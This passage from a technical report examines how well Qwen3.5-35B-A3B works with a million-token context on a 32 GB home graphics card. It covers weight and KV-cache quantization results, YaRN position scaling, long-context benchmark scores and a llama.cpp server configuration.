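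Storing the sensitive parts at higher precision takes little extra memory. By the dimensions on the model card, the DeltaNet output tables have about 250 million parameters, compared with 32.2 billion in the experts. Storing the output tables at 8 bits instead of 4 adds about 0.13 GB. AesSedai, a rival supplier of compressed files, takes the same approach in *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-GGUF*, with most of the experts' weights at 4 or 5 bits and everything else at 8.

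Like Unsloth, Kozyrev and Maiboroda found that the DeltaNet output is sensitive to compression. When they compressed one part of a DeltaNet layer at a time, the output part caused the largest error, 12.7%. The parts that compute α and β, which control how much the layer forgets and writes, were the least sensitive, with errors of 2.1% and 2.6%, but Unsloth had found MXFP4 a poor choice for these two. The formats may explain the difference, since Kozyrev and Maiboroda used NVFP4, which has smaller blocks and finer scales than MXFP4, though the models and measures also differed.

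The table shows some of Unsloth's results, including those for files from AesSedai and another supplier, bartowski. The file names are the suppliers' labels, and the digit after "Q" is the nominal number of bits.

| File | Size | Mean KL divergence | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| bartowski Q2_K_L | 12.9 GB | 0.156 | 3.81 |
| Unsloth Q2_K_XL | 12.9 GB | 0.097 | 2.91 |
| bartowski Q3_K_XL | 17.1 GB | 0.063 | 1.75 |
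| Unsloth Q3_K_XL | 17.2 GB | 0.031 | 0.95 |
| AesSedai IQ4_XS | 17.6 GB | 0.024 | 0.81 |
| Unsloth Q4_K_XL, before 5 March | 20.6 GB | 0.014 | 0.41 |
| bartowski Q4_K_M | 21.2 GB | 0.018 | 0.58 |
| AesSedai Q4_K_M | 22.1 GB | 0.010 | 0.32 |
| Unsloth Q5_K_XL | 24.9 GB | 0.007 | 0.24 |
| Unsloth Q6_K_XL | 30.3 GB | 0.004 | 0.14 |
| Unsloth Q8_K_XL | 38.7 GB | 0.003 | 0.10 |

These sizes are about 7% larger than the ones Unsloth lists, because Unsloth's "GB" are evidently binary gigabytes of 1.074 billion bytes. AesSedai gives its sizes in binary units, and each is exactly 0.83 more than in Unsloth's list, about what the token-prediction layer it added in May should take up. The main 4-bit file since 5 March, which Unsloth lists at 20.7, therefore takes up 22.2 GB, or about 5.1 bits per parameter. At a million tokens, this leaves about 6.3 GB free on a 32 GB card with a 4-bit cache, not 7.8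 GB, and only 1.1 GB with an 8-bit cache, not 2.7 GB.

Unsloth was testing its own product, but AesSedai also measured AesSedai's files and got results within 5% of Unsloth's. Unsloth's files were clearly more accurate than bartowski's at 2 and 3 bits. At 4 bits, AesSedai's larger file was the most accurate in the comparison. slb350 later compared that file with Unsloth's revised one on a few small tasks in *Quantization Insights*, and both solved all ten coding problems.

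If the original model were certain of the next word, a divergence of 0.41, the 99.9th percentile for Unsloth's 4-bit file, would mean that the compressed copy gave that word a probability of 66%, compared with 5% at 2.91, the same percentile for the 2-bit file.

### The faulty first files

Unsloth uploaded its first files on 24 February, the day of the release. Users soon noticed that the popular Q4_K_XL file scored worse than other 4-bit files. Unsloth replaced the files on 27 February and removed MXFP4 layers from three of them, according to the update log on its model card, which arvvvvvv's page *axelle* reproduces. The same update fixed a tool-calling fault that affected every supplier's files.

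One Hacker News user called Unsloth's update "bugfixes for their broken first batch". Unsloth's Daniel Han replied that only the old Q4_K_XL had slightly higher perplexity and that the other files were fine. The user then asked which layers had changed and why, and complained that Unsloth was playing down perplexity and KL divergence while revising its files to improve both measures.

Unsloth's own results support the users' explanation of the fault. On its benchmark page, Unsloth describes MXFP4 as much worse than Q4_K for parts of the attention layers and for the DeltaNet controls, and advises against using it there. These results don't show how much worse the first file was at real tasks, and nobody in the exchange had measured that.

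On 5 March Unsloth revised the files again to reduce the maximum divergence, which is the divergence at the worst single position in the test. The main 4-bit file became larger, and its maximum fell from 5.894 to 2.877. At a position where the original was certain, that would raise the copy's probability for the right word from 0.3% to 5.6%. But the maximum is a poor way to rank files because it depends on one token. The 4-bit file had a higher maximum than the 3-bit file before the revision, and a lower one than the 5-bit file after it.

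### KL divergence and task scores

Unsloth argues that low KL divergence can be misleading because most testers measure it on Wikipedia text in 512-token windows, which favors files calibrated on similar samples. Unsloth calibrates its own files on long chats and tool use. It also cites tests of another company's model, MiniMax-M2.5, by Benjamin Marie, who writes The Kaitchup. In those tests, Unsloth's 2-bit file beat AesSedai's 3-bit file at coding and general knowledge, despite being 11 GB smaller and having worse perplexity and KL divergence.

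Kozyrev and Maiboroda found a clearer case when a mismatch between two programs gave the DeltaNet controls in their compressed model the wrong scales. The model scored 80.8% on a mathematics competition with the fault and 86.7% after they repaired it. Yet the faulty model's perplexity on a 32,000-token text was 6.86, far better than the uncompressed model's 10.35. They think the fault stopped the model from forgetting, which happened to help it predict that text.

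*Benchmarking Quantized LLMs for Local Coding Agents Part 3* (Schwartz, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 500 programming tasks. In GGUF, llama.cpp's file format, the 16-bit version solved 36.2%, the 8-bit version 40.4% and a 5-bit version 38.8%. Compression probably didn't improve the model, because the 16-bit version ran out of time on 275 tasks, compared with 8 for the 8-bit version and 11 for the 5-bit version. Schwartz suspects that running too many agents at once caused many of the timeouts. The original weights solved 46.0% in vLLM, a program for servers, so the choice of software and settings made more difference than going from 16 bits to 5.

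Marie tests compressed models on ordinary benchmark questions, which avoids the problem of interpreting divergence. Unsloth's Qwen3.5 guide reports his results for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the largest model in the family, on 750 questions in coding, science, mathematics and general knowledge. The original got 81.3% right, the 4-bit copy 80.5% and the 3-bit copy 80.7%. With 750 questions, the standard error of each score is about 1.4 points, so the test can't distinguish the three.

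This result only partly applies to the 35B-A3B. In *Summary of Qwen3.5 GGUF Evaluations + My Evaluation Method*, Marie (2026) describes the 397B as very robust, even at about 2 bits. For the other Qwen3.5 models tested, including the 35B-A3B, Marie calls 4 bits "very safe" but advises against 2 bits and warns that 3 bits are not always enough. Marie also cautions that even 1,000 questions are too few to be certain.

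The small Qwen3.5-4B lost more. In *Quantize the Target, Quantize the Drafter*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) found that a standard 4-bit copy scored 2.0 to 2.6 points lower on three benchmarks. They then trained the copy to match the original's probabilities, which recovered the whole loss on the instruction-following test but less than half on the two knowledge tests.

### Compressed weights and long texts

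Nearly all of these tests used short prompts. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) compared five Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with their compressed copies on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The 8-bit copies lost less than 1% in accuracy on average. The 4-bit copies lost more accuracy at finding facts hidden in a text as the text got longer. In the worst case, the average loss reached 23% at 128,000 tokens.

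The results depended heavily on the method and the model. AWQ, a calibrated 4-bit method, lost 1.8% of accuracy on average across all tasks, while BNB-nf4, which uses no calibration, lost 6.9%. On a multilingual search task, BNB-nf4 reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 59% but didn't reduce Qwen2.5 72B's. The files people use for Qwen3.5 are calibrated and keep the sensitive layers at higher precision, so BNB-nf4's losses don't predict well how those files will perform. But the study shows that good scores on short prompts don't guarantee good scores on long ones.

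In the DeltaNet layers, each new state depends on the previous one, so errors might build up over a long text. Kozyrev and Maiboroda tested this by running the state update with and without 4-bit errors on the same text. The error in the state was 13.0% after 256 tokens and 12.3% after 32,768. It did not build up because the layer replaces the old value for a key instead of adding to it, which also removes much of the old error.

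In their other tests, the model with every DeltaNet and attention layer at 4 bits averaged 85.1% on five benchmarks, compared with 85.6% for the original. It also found every hidden fact in texts of up to 64,000 tokens, the longest they tested.

"Near-lossless" is therefore a fair description of well-made 4-bit weights on short prompts. Judging by the closely related Qwen3.8-27B, it also seems to hold at a few tens of thousands of tokens, but applying it to a million tokens is an extrapolation.

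### How programs compress the KV cache

The program has to compress keys and values as it produces them, before it can measure how later tokens will use them. An error in a key changes how much weight the model gives that token, and an error in a value changes the information the model gets from the token.

Keys often have a few positions, or channels, that are large for almost every token. If each block comes from a single token's key, these channels set the scale and the smaller numbers lose precision. KIVI, an earlier method, gives each key channel its own scale over 32 consecutive tokens, while values share scales within a token. *InnerQ* (2026) does the opposite to make the calculation faster. The choice affects how many bits keys need. In *Memory-Efficient Speculative Decoding with Quantized Draft KV Cache* (2026), giving keys 8 bits and values 4 beat the reverse by 10.9 points when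 each token had its own scale. The advantage disappeared when each key channel had its own scale.

*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and Hadian, 2025) handles large channels by rotating each key or value vector at random before rounding it. Rotation preserves the vector's length but spreads a large number across all its entries. In a vector of 256 numbers, a single value of 16 would typically become 256 values of around 1. The rotated numbers follow a known bell curve, so the program can use one fixed set of rounding levels for every key and value. *PolyKV* (2026) lists the eight levels for 3 bits, which run from −2.152 to 2.152 standard deviations and are closer together near zero. To score a key, the program can rotate the query in the same way, because rotating both leaves their dot product unchanged.

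Zandieh and colleagues proved that with b bits per number, the average squared error is at most (√3π/2) / 4ᵇ of the vector's squared length. This limit is 4.3% at 3 bits and 1.1% at 4 bits, which is within a factor of about 2.7 of the best any method could achieve. The proof doesn't cover how these errors affect the model's answers.

In the TurboQuant paper, Zandieh and colleagues reported no loss of answer quality at 3.5 bits, but others had trouble reproducing this. The original team had released no code, so developers wrote their own. According to *AnchorKV* (2026), matching the published results required leaving the first two and last two layers uncompressed. *OScaR* (2026) left out the method's 1-bit correction step because it made results worse.

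### What a compressed cache does to accuracy

TurboQuant+, an open-source version of the method, includes tests on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with 8-bit weights. In windows of 512 tokens, the mean KL divergence from a 16-bit cache was 0.0015 with llama.cpp's 8-bit cache, 0.0081 with its 4-bit cache, and 0.0161 with TurboQuant+'s own format, which uses about 3.5 bits. The 4-bit cache did less damage than 4-bit weights. On texts of 32,000 tokens, perplexity was 0.3% higher with the 4-bit cache than with the 8-bit cache, and 1.6% higher with the 3.5-bit format.

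Users can easily miss a fault when the model still writes fluent text, as it did with an early version of TurboQuant+. The program rotated the keys and values but skipped the matching rotations elsewhere because of the way llama.cpp handles hybrid models. The model's perplexity was 165.6 instead of 6.1, and the developers had been running speed tests on this faulty version.

Windows of 512 tokens test a cache only lightly. localbench's *Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with q8_0 and q4_0 KV cache* used about 250,000 tokens of varied text, including long documents, and kept the weights at 16 bits. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has the same layers as the 3.5 version, the mean divergence with an 8-bit cache was 0.039. With a 4-bit cache, it was between 0.087 and 0.117 for the two Qwen3.6 models. Nearly all of the divergence came from long documents, where it reached 0.581 at 4 bits. Unsloth's 2-bit weights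 averaged 0.097, though on different text. The localbench tests used a version of llama.cpp that already rotates the cache in a similar way to TurboQuant.

TurboQuant+'s small rise in perplexity doesn't necessarily contradict this. Perplexity can stay almost the same while the probabilities of individual tokens move up and down, and the two projects used different texts and model versions. But localbench's result is a good reason not to conclude from perplexity alone that a 4-bit cache loses almost no accuracy on long texts.

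Hybrid models seem to tolerate cache compression better than models with attention in every layer. *FlagRot* (2026) tested several 4-bit methods and found mean divergences of 0.004 to 0.008 for the hybrid Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 0.012 to 0.044 for Qwen3-8B. Keeping the first four and the latest 128 tokens at 16 bits reduced the hybrid's mean divergence to about 0.003. On the older Qwen2.5-7B, the simpler 4-bit methods failed outright, with divergences above 0.6.

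*A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, by Kurtić, Goin and Marques, includes the longest direct test of answers. They tested how well Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has attention in every layer, retrieved particular parts of conversations up to 256,000 tokens long. It scored 45.8% with a 16-bit cache, 43.1% with an 8-bit cache and 42.3% with TurboQuant at 4 bits, but these differences could be due to chance. At 3 bits it scored 31.2%, with most of the loss at 128,000 tokens and above. On reasoning tasks, a similar model kept about 96% of its accuracy with the 4-bit cache. The paper recommends 8 bits as the default, partly because TurboQuant was slower.

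Compressing both the weights and the cache can do more harm than their separate effects would suggest. Kozyrev and Maiboroda found that an 8-bit cache raised perplexity at 32,000 tokens by 0.13 with the original weights and by 0.41 with 4-bit weights. The harm from cache compression also grew further into the text, unlike the harm from weight compression. Choosing the cache's scales by calibration removed 83% of the larger increase, and benchmark scores did not change in either case.

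Nvidia tested 4-bit weights and a 4-bit cache together on its own hybrid models. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), this combination kept a median of 99.36% of the original model's accuracy over 35 benchmarks, compared with 99.52% with an 8-bit cache. However, Nvidia had trained the compressed model to match the original, which the makers of ordinary GGUF files do not do. It also made the 8-bit cache the release default because of speed and software support.

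Unsloth's guide suggests trying a 16-bit cache in the bf16 format if Qwen3.5 produces gibberish. This is weak evidence against quantization, because llama.cpp already uses a 16-bit cache by default, in a different format called f16. Both formats take the same memory, but bf16 can represent much larger numbers, so the advice may be meant for values too large for f16. The guide also mentions a context length set too low as a possible cause of the gibberish.

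Calling the cache "near-lossless" is reasonable at 8 bits for most uses, and at 4 bits for short texts. It is doubtful at 4 bits for long documents, where localbench found large changes in Qwen's predictions. An 8-bit cache is safer, but with a million tokens it leaves only about 1 GB of a 32 GB card for everything else. Most people who want the full window on such a card will need the 4-bit cache, though that window is about four times as long as the longest of these tests.

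## Benchmarks: how well the model uses a long text

A program can load a million tokens into memory even if the model can't find a fact in them or combine facts from different places. In independent tests of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, simple retrieval was almost perfect up to about 512,000 tokens but clearly worse at a million. Questions that needed two separate passages were harder at every length, and near a million tokens the model answered little more than half correctly. Those tests ran on data-centre cards, probably without compression.

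### How the model encodes position

By itself, the score that a full-attention layer computes from a query and a key takes no account of how far apart the two tokens are. Rotary position encoding adds that information. The program takes 64 of the 256 numbers in each query and key and treats them as 32 pairs. Each pair gives the coordinates of a point on a plane, and the program rotates the point around the origin by an angle that depends on the token's position, m:

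angle = m × θᵢ, where θᵢ = 10,000,000^(−i/32) and i runs from 0 to 31

The angles are in radians, and the 10,000,000 is a setting on the model card. The fastest pair turns about 57 degrees per token and completes a circle in just over six tokens, while the slowest would need about 38 million.

When the program multiplies a query at position m by a key at position n, position affects each pair's contribution only through the difference between the two angles, (m − n) × θᵢ. The encoding therefore represents distance, so a word 100 tokens back has the same angle differences on page 5 of a document as on page 500. Fast-rotating pairs distinguish neighboring tokens but soon repeat their angles, while slow-rotating pairs distinguish near tokens from distant ones. The DeltaNet layers don't use this encoding because they process tokens in order, which already makes their state depend on that order.

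Beyond the native 262,144 tokens, the fast pairs only repeat angles from training, but the slow pairs reach new ones. The slowest pair turns 2.5 degrees over the native window and 9.6 degrees over 1,010,000 tokens. *Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Nvidia paper on extending context windows, explains that such unfamiliar angles make attention scores erratic. It also explains that attention spreads more thinly over irrelevant tokens as the number of keys grows.

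### What YaRN changes

YaRN addresses both problems without retraining the model. The program calculates how many circles each pair makes within the native window. With YaRN's standard thresholds, a pair that makes more than 32 circles keeps its speed. The program slows pairs that make less than one circle by a chosen factor, and slows the pairs in between by less.

The model card, as DeepInfra reproduces it, sets the original length to 262,144 and the factor to 4. This extends the window to 1,048,576 positions, slightly more than the card's limit of 1,010,000. By calculation, 15 of the 32 pairs keep their speed, ten slow to a quarter of their old speed, and seven slow down by less. At 1,010,000 tokens, the slowest pair has turned 2.4 degrees, within the range it covered in training.

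YaRN also multiplies the rotated numbers by 0.1 × ln 4 + 1, or about 1.14, to counter the thinner spread of attention. This applies to both the query and the key, so the rotated numbers contribute about 30% more to the score, and attention concentrates more on the best matches.

The card warns that the well-known open-source programs implement static YaRN, which uses the same factor for every prompt. The model was trained on all the original angles that occur in a 2,000-token prompt, but with a factor of 4 the slow pairs still turn at a quarter of their original speed. For two tokens 1,000 positions apart, those pairs give the angles for a distance of 250, while the fast pairs still give the angles for 1,000. The model wasn't trained on such mixtures, so its answers to short prompts may get worse.

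The card therefore advises switching YaRN on only for long texts and choosing the smallest factor that covers them. For a typical length of 524,288 tokens, twice the native window, it recommends a factor of 2. The slow pairs then turn at half speed instead of a quarter, so the angles differ less from those in training.

Changing the factor during a conversation is awkward because programs usually store keys in the KV cache after rotating them. The cached keys would still have the angles for the old factor, while new queries would have the angles for the new one.

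### Three kinds of test

In the simplest test, the tester hides one fact in a long text and asks the model for it. For example, the tester might put the sentence "The special magic number for cloudy-singing is 2952447" into a collection of essays and ask for the number. The tester can move the sentence to see whether the model misses facts at particular depths. The task is fairly easy because the question repeats the unusual wording of the hidden sentence.

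A harder version plants several facts in the text. *PI-Mem* (Liu, Song et al., 2026) gives an example in which 130,778 tokens of essays contain four different numbers for "cloudy-singing". The model has to return all four, and its score is the share it finds, so a model that stops at the first match scores 0.25.

The third kind of test requires reasoning across the document. HotpotQA is a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph. For example, a question might ask where a company's founder was born. One article names the founder and another gives the birthplace without mentioning the company, so the model can't recognize the second article as relevant until it has used the first. To make the test long, the tester places both among unrelated articles. One of Liu and colleagues' examples has 1,600 articles and 226,114 tokens.

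RULER, a widely used set of 13 artificial tasks, includes all three kinds. It also has tasks in which the model follows a chain of variable assignments or finds the most common words in a text. A program generates the texts, so testers can make them any length, and most published scores at a million tokens come from RULER. RULER scores are less informative about real documents, where the relevant passage may not stand out so clearly.

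### Alibaba's own long-text scores

Alibaba's model card reports two long-context tests for the 35B-A3B, neither of them RULER.

| Test | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR | 58.5 | 66.1 | 68.0 |
| LongBench v2 | 59.0 | 60.6 | 56.8 |

AA-LCR, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, has 100 questions that require reasoning across several real documents, such as company reports and legal texts. The document sets average about 100,000 tokens each. The 35B-A3B scores well below both other models on this benchmark, although the 27B has fewer total parameters. The 27B's dense design or its larger number of full-attention layers might help it combine information.

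LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing would score about 25. The questions cover six kinds of realistic task, including questions about several documents, long conversations and code. Most of the texts have fewer than 128,000 words, but the longest have about two million. With 503 questions, the standard error of each score is about 2.2 points, so the test doesn't clearly separate the three models.

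Neither result shows how well the model works at a million tokens. The AA-LCR texts are about a tenth of that length and fit well within the native window. LongBench v2 includes some very long texts, but the card gives one average for all lengths, and the shorter texts contribute most to it.

Liu and colleagues ran LongBench v2 on the 35B-A3B themselves and separated the results by text length. The model scored only 50.7 overall in their test, probably because they turned off thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before it answers. On the 108 questions with the longest texts, it scored 47.2 both with and without YaRN.

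### Results from 128,000 to a million tokens

Liu and colleagues also tested the 35B-A3B on RULER, again with thinking off, using 64 questions per task at each length. They reported results for the HotpotQA questions separately from those for 11 other RULER tasks. The table shows the percentage scores when the model read the whole text directly. "YaRN" means YaRN with a factor of 4.

| Length, 11 tasks | Without YaRN | With YaRN | Length, HotpotQA | Without YaRN | With YaRN |
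|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128K | 97.4 | 97.5 | 112K | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| 256K | 96.1 | 97.2 | 224K | 73.4 | 68.8 |
| 512K | 95.8 | 96.2 | 448K | 62.5 | 59.4 |
| 1M | 75.6 | 86.6 | 896K | 37.5 | 56.3 |

On the 11 tasks, the model did almost as well at 512K, twice its native length, as at 128K, even without YaRN. YaRN helped a lot at a million tokens, but the model still scored nearly ten points lower than at 512K.

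The HotpotQA scores fell much earlier. Without YaRN, the model got 87.5% right at 7K and 73.4% at 224K, so it was already losing accuracy inside its native window. With YaRN, it fell from 82.8% at 7K to 56.3% at 896K. Each score is based on only 64 questions and has a standard error of up to about six points, so small differences between columns are unreliable, but the overall decline is too large to be chance.

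These scores may understate what the model can do with thinking on, particularly for questions that need several steps. But thinking takes up part of the context window and makes the user wait longer.

On prompts from 8K to 64K, static YaRN with a factor of 4 lowered scores on the 11 tasks slightly, by 0.8 to 1.8 points. Liu and colleagues didn't test the factor of 2 that the card recommends for half a million tokens. The model scored 95.8 at 512K without any scaling, so a smaller factor could have improved retrieval there only a little.

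Scores for a related model also decline with length. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct is an earlier model with the same three-to-one mix of layers and the same attention dimensions. In Qwen's own RULER tests with YaRN, which used 260 questions at each length, it scored 96.0 at 128K, 93.5 at 256K, 86.9 at 512K and 80.3 at 1,000K.

*TuringLLM* (2026), a technical report on a different model, includes RULER scores for three smaller Qwen3.5 models that had not yet been trained as chat assistants. The 9B version scored 88.9 at 128K and 81.8 at 256K, and the 2B version scored 75.8 and 65.1. All three scored 7 to 11 points lower at 256K than at 128K.

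RULER scores from different testers aren't directly comparable. Qwen and Tang et al. both tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 at about a million tokens with the same extension method, Dual Chunk Attention, but Qwen reported 72.8 and Tang et al. reported 56.9. That 16-point gap is larger than most differences between models, so it's safer to compare scores from a single table.

### Extending the window without retraining

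Tang and colleagues compared several ways of extending that model's context. The model has full attention in every layer and the same native context length as Qwen3.5. They used 1,300 RULER questions at each length and repeated the test on three separately generated sets.

| Method | 256K (native) | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extension | 74.7 | 67.2 | 26.8 |
| YaRN | 62.2 | 59.8 | 57.7 |
| Dynamic NTK | 74.9 | 69.8 | 53.0 |
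| Dual Chunk Attention | 75.4 | 65.7 | 56.9 |
| Jet-Long | 74.7 | 72.0 | 64.0 |

YaRN more than doubled the model's score at a million tokens, and no older method scored higher. But it lowered the score by 12.5 points at the native length, and at 512K the model scored higher without any extension. On a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, YaRN reduced the score at 16K from 70.3 to 17.2, partly because the model often returned an empty answer.

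Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost far less on short prompts in Liu and colleagues' tests, possibly because of its design. YaRN changes only the ten full-attention layers, where only a quarter of each key's numbers encode position, and leaves the other 30 layers unchanged.

Dynamic NTK and Jet-Long avoid most of the damage by adjusting to the length of the prompt. Jet-Long keeps the original positions for nearby tokens, within a window of 2,048 tokens in the main experiments. For more distant tokens, it divides each position by G and rounds down, where L is the current length and W the native window:

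G = L / W, rounded up to a whole number

For a prompt of 200,000 tokens, G is 1 and the model works as usual. At 300,000 tokens G is 2, and at a million it's 4, so each group of four neighboring tokens shares a position when the model attends to it from far away. The tokens keep separate keys and values, so the model can still tell their contents apart, but it loses some information about their order. The program stores keys with their original rotation and corrects the angles whenever it uses them, which lets G change during a conversation.

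Jet-Long scored 6.3 points higher than YaRN at a million tokens and 12.2 higher at 512K. In speed tests on smaller Qwen3 models with 64K to 128K tokens, it slowed prefill by 7–12% compared with the same attention software without the extension. It still needs the full KV cache.

Tang and colleagues didn't test Jet-Long on Qwen3.5, but they did test it on Jet-Nemotron, which is also a family of hybrid models and has a native window of 32K. Jet-Long raised the 2-billion-parameter version's score at 128K from 8.5 to 33.8. The method evidently works with a hybrid design, but 33.8 is still a poor score.

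### Splitting the text instead

A user can give the model a million-token document in pieces. PI-Mem, Liu and colleagues' own method, divides the text into chunks of 15,000 tokens. The model reads each chunk separately, together with the question and a shared set of notes, and reports any new evidence. It then merges this evidence into the notes and reads the chunks again. After up to three rounds, it answers from the notes alone. The second reading can find a passage whose relevance depends on something in another chunk, as in the company founder example.

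With the model as downloaded, this approach scored 95.2 on the 11 RULER tasks at a million tokens, compared with 86.6 for direct reading with YaRN. On HotpotQA at 896K, it scored 64.1 against 56.3, a difference of only five questions. After Liu and colleagues trained the model for the method, the scores rose to 96.9 on RULER and 76.6 on HotpotQA. On LongBench v2's longest texts, the approach got 58.3% right without that training, compared with 47.2% for direct reading, which suggests that the benefit isn't limited to artificial tests.

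Splitting the text also reduces computation. Liu and colleagues estimate that answering a question at 896K takes about 72 quadrillion operations with direct reading and about 13 quadrillion with the trained version of PI-Mem. Each call needs a window of only a few tens of thousands of tokens, so cache memory is no longer a problem. At 112K, though, direct reading took less than half as long and the untrained method scored 11 points lower on HotpotQA, so splitting is mainly useful for very long texts.

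The way the model keeps its notes also affects its answers. MemAgent, an older method, reads the chunks in order and rewrites its notes after each one. In the "cloudy-singing" example, the model treated each new number as a correction of the previous one and answered with only the fourth.

Ordinary keyword search was less reliable. Liu and colleagues retrieved the six chunks that best matched the question's words and gave the model only those. This scored 46.9 on HotpotQA at 112K, far below direct reading, but 53.1 at 896K, about the same as direct reading with YaRN.

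In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) trained the later Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to read chosen parts of a document and call fresh copies of itself for subtasks, with only 8,000 tokens of context for each copy. On OOLONG-synth, a test of gathering and counting information spread through a text, it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a million-token window once documents exceeded 40,000 tokens. The standard model lacks this training, so shortening its window alone won't produce the same result.

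### Tests with compressed weights and cache

Liu and colleagues ran each copy of the model on two H200 cards, which have ample room for the uncompressed weights and a full 16-bit cache. On a 32 GB home card, any errors from quantization add to the accuracy lost as the text gets longer.

The closest test to the home setup comes from signalnine's March 2026 code contribution, *CUDA port of TurboQuant3 KV cache*. It ran Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on an RTX 5090, with 4-bit weights and a cache of about 3.5 bits per number. The test hid one fact at 11 different depths in texts from 4K to 256K tokens. The model found it in 73 of 77 trials, including all 11 at 256K, compared with 72 of 77 with an 8-bit cache.

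An earlier version of the same code found none of them, because it matched numbers in the query with the wrong numbers in the key. The result after the repair is good evidence that a heavily compressed copy can retrieve a single fact anywhere in its native window. The contribution's maximum context of about a million tokens is an estimate of what fits in memory. The retrieval test stopped at 256K, where the model doesn't need YaRN.

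Another user did fill most of a million-token window, with the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. *Serving Qwen3.5-397B-A17B at 1M Tokens on 2× DGX Spark*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, describes a setup with two of Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, 4-bit weights, and a cache with 4-bit keys and 2-bit values. The user loaded 900,000 tokens and measured speed, but did not test whether the model could answer questions about them. The post also reports a score of 89 out of 100 for tool use, but that test used about 272,000 tokens over 69 scenarios, or roughly 4,000 each, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model uses long texts.

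None of these tests measured accuracy with 4-bit weights, a 4-bit cache and a million tokens of input, the combination in Alibaba's February claim. The best available estimate for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is therefore the uncompressed model's score of 86.6 on the 11 RULER tasks. The compressed copy may well score lower, given how much a 4-bit cache changed the predictions of the similar Qwen3.6 models on long documents. At the 7.5 to 15 minutes per million tokens calculated earlier, a home card would take between four and seven days just to read the texts for those 704 questions.

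## The software people used and its early faults

An inference program runs the downloaded model so that people and other programs can send prompts to it. The most widely used one for home machines, llama.cpp, could run Qwen3.5 models two weeks before Alibaba released the 35B-A3B. In the first weeks, though, a faulty template caused problems with tool calls, and several programs kept reprocessing whole prompts from the start. This reprocessing matters most for long texts, because a home graphics card needs minutes to process a million tokens even once.

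### From the file to the answer

The program first loads the weights. A GGUF file also contains the vocabulary, the layer dimensions and the chat template, so a single download is enough for text. The program then reserves memory for the KV cache. llama.cpp reserves memory for the whole window at launch, so a window that is too large causes an error then rather than halfway through a document.

The model only continues a sequence of tokens. To hold a conversation, the program applies the chat template, a short script that joins the user's messages, the model's earlier answers and descriptions of any tools into one text, with markers showing who wrote each part. Qwen's template normally leaves out the model's reasoning from earlier turns.

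After prefill, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one. Unsloth's Qwen3.5 guide recommends picking from the 20 most likely tokens. For general questions in thinking mode, it recommends a temperature (the setting for randomness) of 1.0 and a penalty of 1.5 on tokens that have already appeared, to stop the model from repeating itself. For precise coding, it recommends a temperature of 0.6 and no penalty, presumably because code has to repeat the same names.

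Finally, the program accepts requests at a web address on the user's machine. The llama.cpp server accepts both OpenAI and Anthropic request formats, so software written for a hosted model can often use the local one once the user changes the address it connects to.

### The main programs

llama.cpp is an open-source program in C and C++ that runs on Nvidia, AMD and Apple graphics hardware and on ordinary processors. JJJYmmm (2026), in *support qwen3.5 series*, contributed the code for this model family after testing it on preview weights from the Qwen team, with and without images. The maintainers merged it on 10 February. During the review, JJJYmmm also changed the order in which GGUF files store some DeltaNet weights, to avoid needless copying. Making that change after the release would have broken existing files.

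Several programs build on llama.cpp and are easier to use. LM Studio is a desktop app for finding models and chatting with them, and Ollama starts a model with one short command. Unsloth Studio, which could run Qwen3.5 from 17 March, works in a browser and adds web search, code execution and further training. Unsloth also offers a desktop app.

On Macs, the main alternative is MLX, Apple's framework. It uses different files, which volunteers had to make. mlx-community made *Qwen3.5-9B-MLX-8bit* with a branch of the conversion program that fixed how Qwen3.5's layers were compressed. For the 35B-A3B, spicyneuron's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B MLX 4.8bit* offered a text-only file that keeps the sensitive layers at higher precision, and a separate file that accepts images.

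vLLM and SGLang are mainly for servers with many users. DeepInfra's copy of Alibaba's model card lists both as compatible with the release, along with KTransformers. vLLM's *Qwen/Qwen3.5-35B-A3B* requires version 0.17.0 or later and lists a single 24 GB card as enough for 4-bit weights. In August, vLLM (2026) described its support for running prefill and decoding of Qwen3.5 on separate data-centre hardware as "now mature".

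According to Alibaba's model card, the well-known open-source programs support static YaRN. One user, whose notes FriendliAI reproduces, ran the successor Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on a server with a window of 524,288 tokens, twice its native length, but didn't benchmark its answers. vLLM's instructions for the 35B-A3B only go up to the native window and don't include settings for YaRN or a compressed cache. llama.cpp's documentation covers both, and the program has six compressed cache formats between 4 and 8 bits, so it is the best-documented way to run a million tokens on a 32 GB card.

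### A set-up for a 32 GB card

The command below starts llama.cpp's server with a million-token window. Its options come from Debian's August 2026 manual page for *llama-server*. The combination is based on that page and the memory calculations, not on a published test at this length.

```
llama-server \
  -hf unsloth/Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-GGUF:UD-Q4_K_XL --no-mmproj \
  --ctx-size 1010000 --gpu-layers all --flash-attn on \
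  --cache-type-k q4_0 --cache-type-v q4_0 \
  --rope-scaling yarn --rope-scale 4 --yarn-orig-ctx 262144 \
  --parallel 1 --checkpoint-min-step 32768 \
  --temp 1.0 --top-k 20 --top-p 0.95 --min-p 0 \
  --presence-penalty 1.5
```

The second line downloads Unsloth's main 4-bit file, which is 22.2 GB. The 3-bit file is nearly 4 GB smaller, but its KL divergence was about twice as high in Unsloth's tests. The option `--no-mmproj` saves memory by leaving out the vision part, so the model can't read images.

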